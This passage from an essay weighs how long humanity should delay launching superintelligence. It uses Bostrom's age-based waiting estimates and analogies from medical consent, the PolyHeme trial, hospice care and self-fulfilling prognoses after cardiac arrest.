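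Even members of one family might disagree about how long to wait. Marta, the invented tester of AI models, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and she, her father and her son each care only about their own life expectancy, Bostrom's formula can give a rough estimate of how long each would want to wait, using ordinary death rates for their ages.

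| | Chance of dying in the next year | Would wait about | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's father, 76 | 4 to 5% | 6 years | 43% |
| Marta, 38 | 0.1% | 25 years | 6% |
| Her son, 6 | 0.01% | 35 years | 2% |

The grandfather's best launch date would be a terrible one for the boy. But the old man would probably choose to wait for his grandson's sake, and Marta might want to hurry a little for her father's. Bostrom thinks such feelings roughly cancel out across the population. He accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and he points out that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour launching sooner.

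Medicine has procedures for patients who can't consent. Parents decide for small children, but they are supposed to act in the child's interest, and a doctor wouldn't let a healthy six-year-old have an operation with a 43% death rate for his grandfather's benefit. Since 1996, American rules have let researchers test treatments on unconscious patients without their consent if the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unsatisfactory. The researchers must first consult the community where the trial will take place.

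One such trial, in the mid-2000s, gave a blood substitute called PolyHeme to badly injured people at American trauma centres. Residents who objected could wear a bracelet saying so. Patients who received it died somewhat more often than the others, and the regulator never approved it. A worldwide vote of the sort Häggström wants would resemble the consultation, but people who objected would have no way to opt out of the risk from a superintelligence. A majority vote could make the decision more legitimate and would be far better than leaving it to a few companies, but it wouldn't mean that the people who voted no, or children too young to vote, had consented.

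A doctor must also mention other treatments. One LessWrong reader complained that Bostrom had modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but had given no probability that medicine would greatly extend life without superintelligence. Others brought up freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom works through a case in which death rates fall sharply before the launch of superintelligence, and finds that it justifies longer pauses, though mostly not very long ones. He told the readers that progress on ageing had been slow and that few people had ever wanted to be frozen. But he thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, and he counted this as another reason to pause late.

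### When giving up causes the death

Hospice raises the same question of consent. A patient who chooses it gives up only her own treatment, and she can later return to chemotherapy. If a government took Smith's advice about its environment, or the LessWrong commenter's about AI, it would end treatment for people who still wanted it. Smith asks whether humanity, "that's you and me", can accept that extinction is close, but one person can't accept it on another's behalf.

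A wrong prognosis can also make itself come true. If intensive care doctors predict that a patient in a coma after a cardiac arrest won't recover, and they switch off life support, he dies, and his death seems to confirm the prediction. In 2016 Jonathan Elmer and colleagues compared American patients whose doctors withdrew life support within three days for this reason with similar patients who stayed on it longer. They estimated that about 2,300 Americans a year might be dying because doctors stopped too soon, and that nearly two thirds of them might have recovered reasonably well. Guidelines now tell doctors to wait at least 72 hours before making such a prediction and to rely on several tests.

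The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 60% if people keep working on safety and regulation, and 90% if they stop. An influential forecaster announces that it is 90% whatever anyone does. If everyone believes her and stops, the chance becomes 90%, and later events are unlikely to reveal her error because the people who could have proved her wrong are no longer working on the problem.

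Operating too early has the same fault, since a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn that a safer method was two years away. Waiting to launch and continuing to work both keep more choices open, although Bostrom is right that many very old and very ill people would die during the wait.

A safety researcher can still quit to spend time with her family or raise money for bed nets. Her leaving changes humanity's odds very little, and she may live better for it. The danger comes when she persuades a whole field or a government to stop too, because her prognosis then helps cause what happens.
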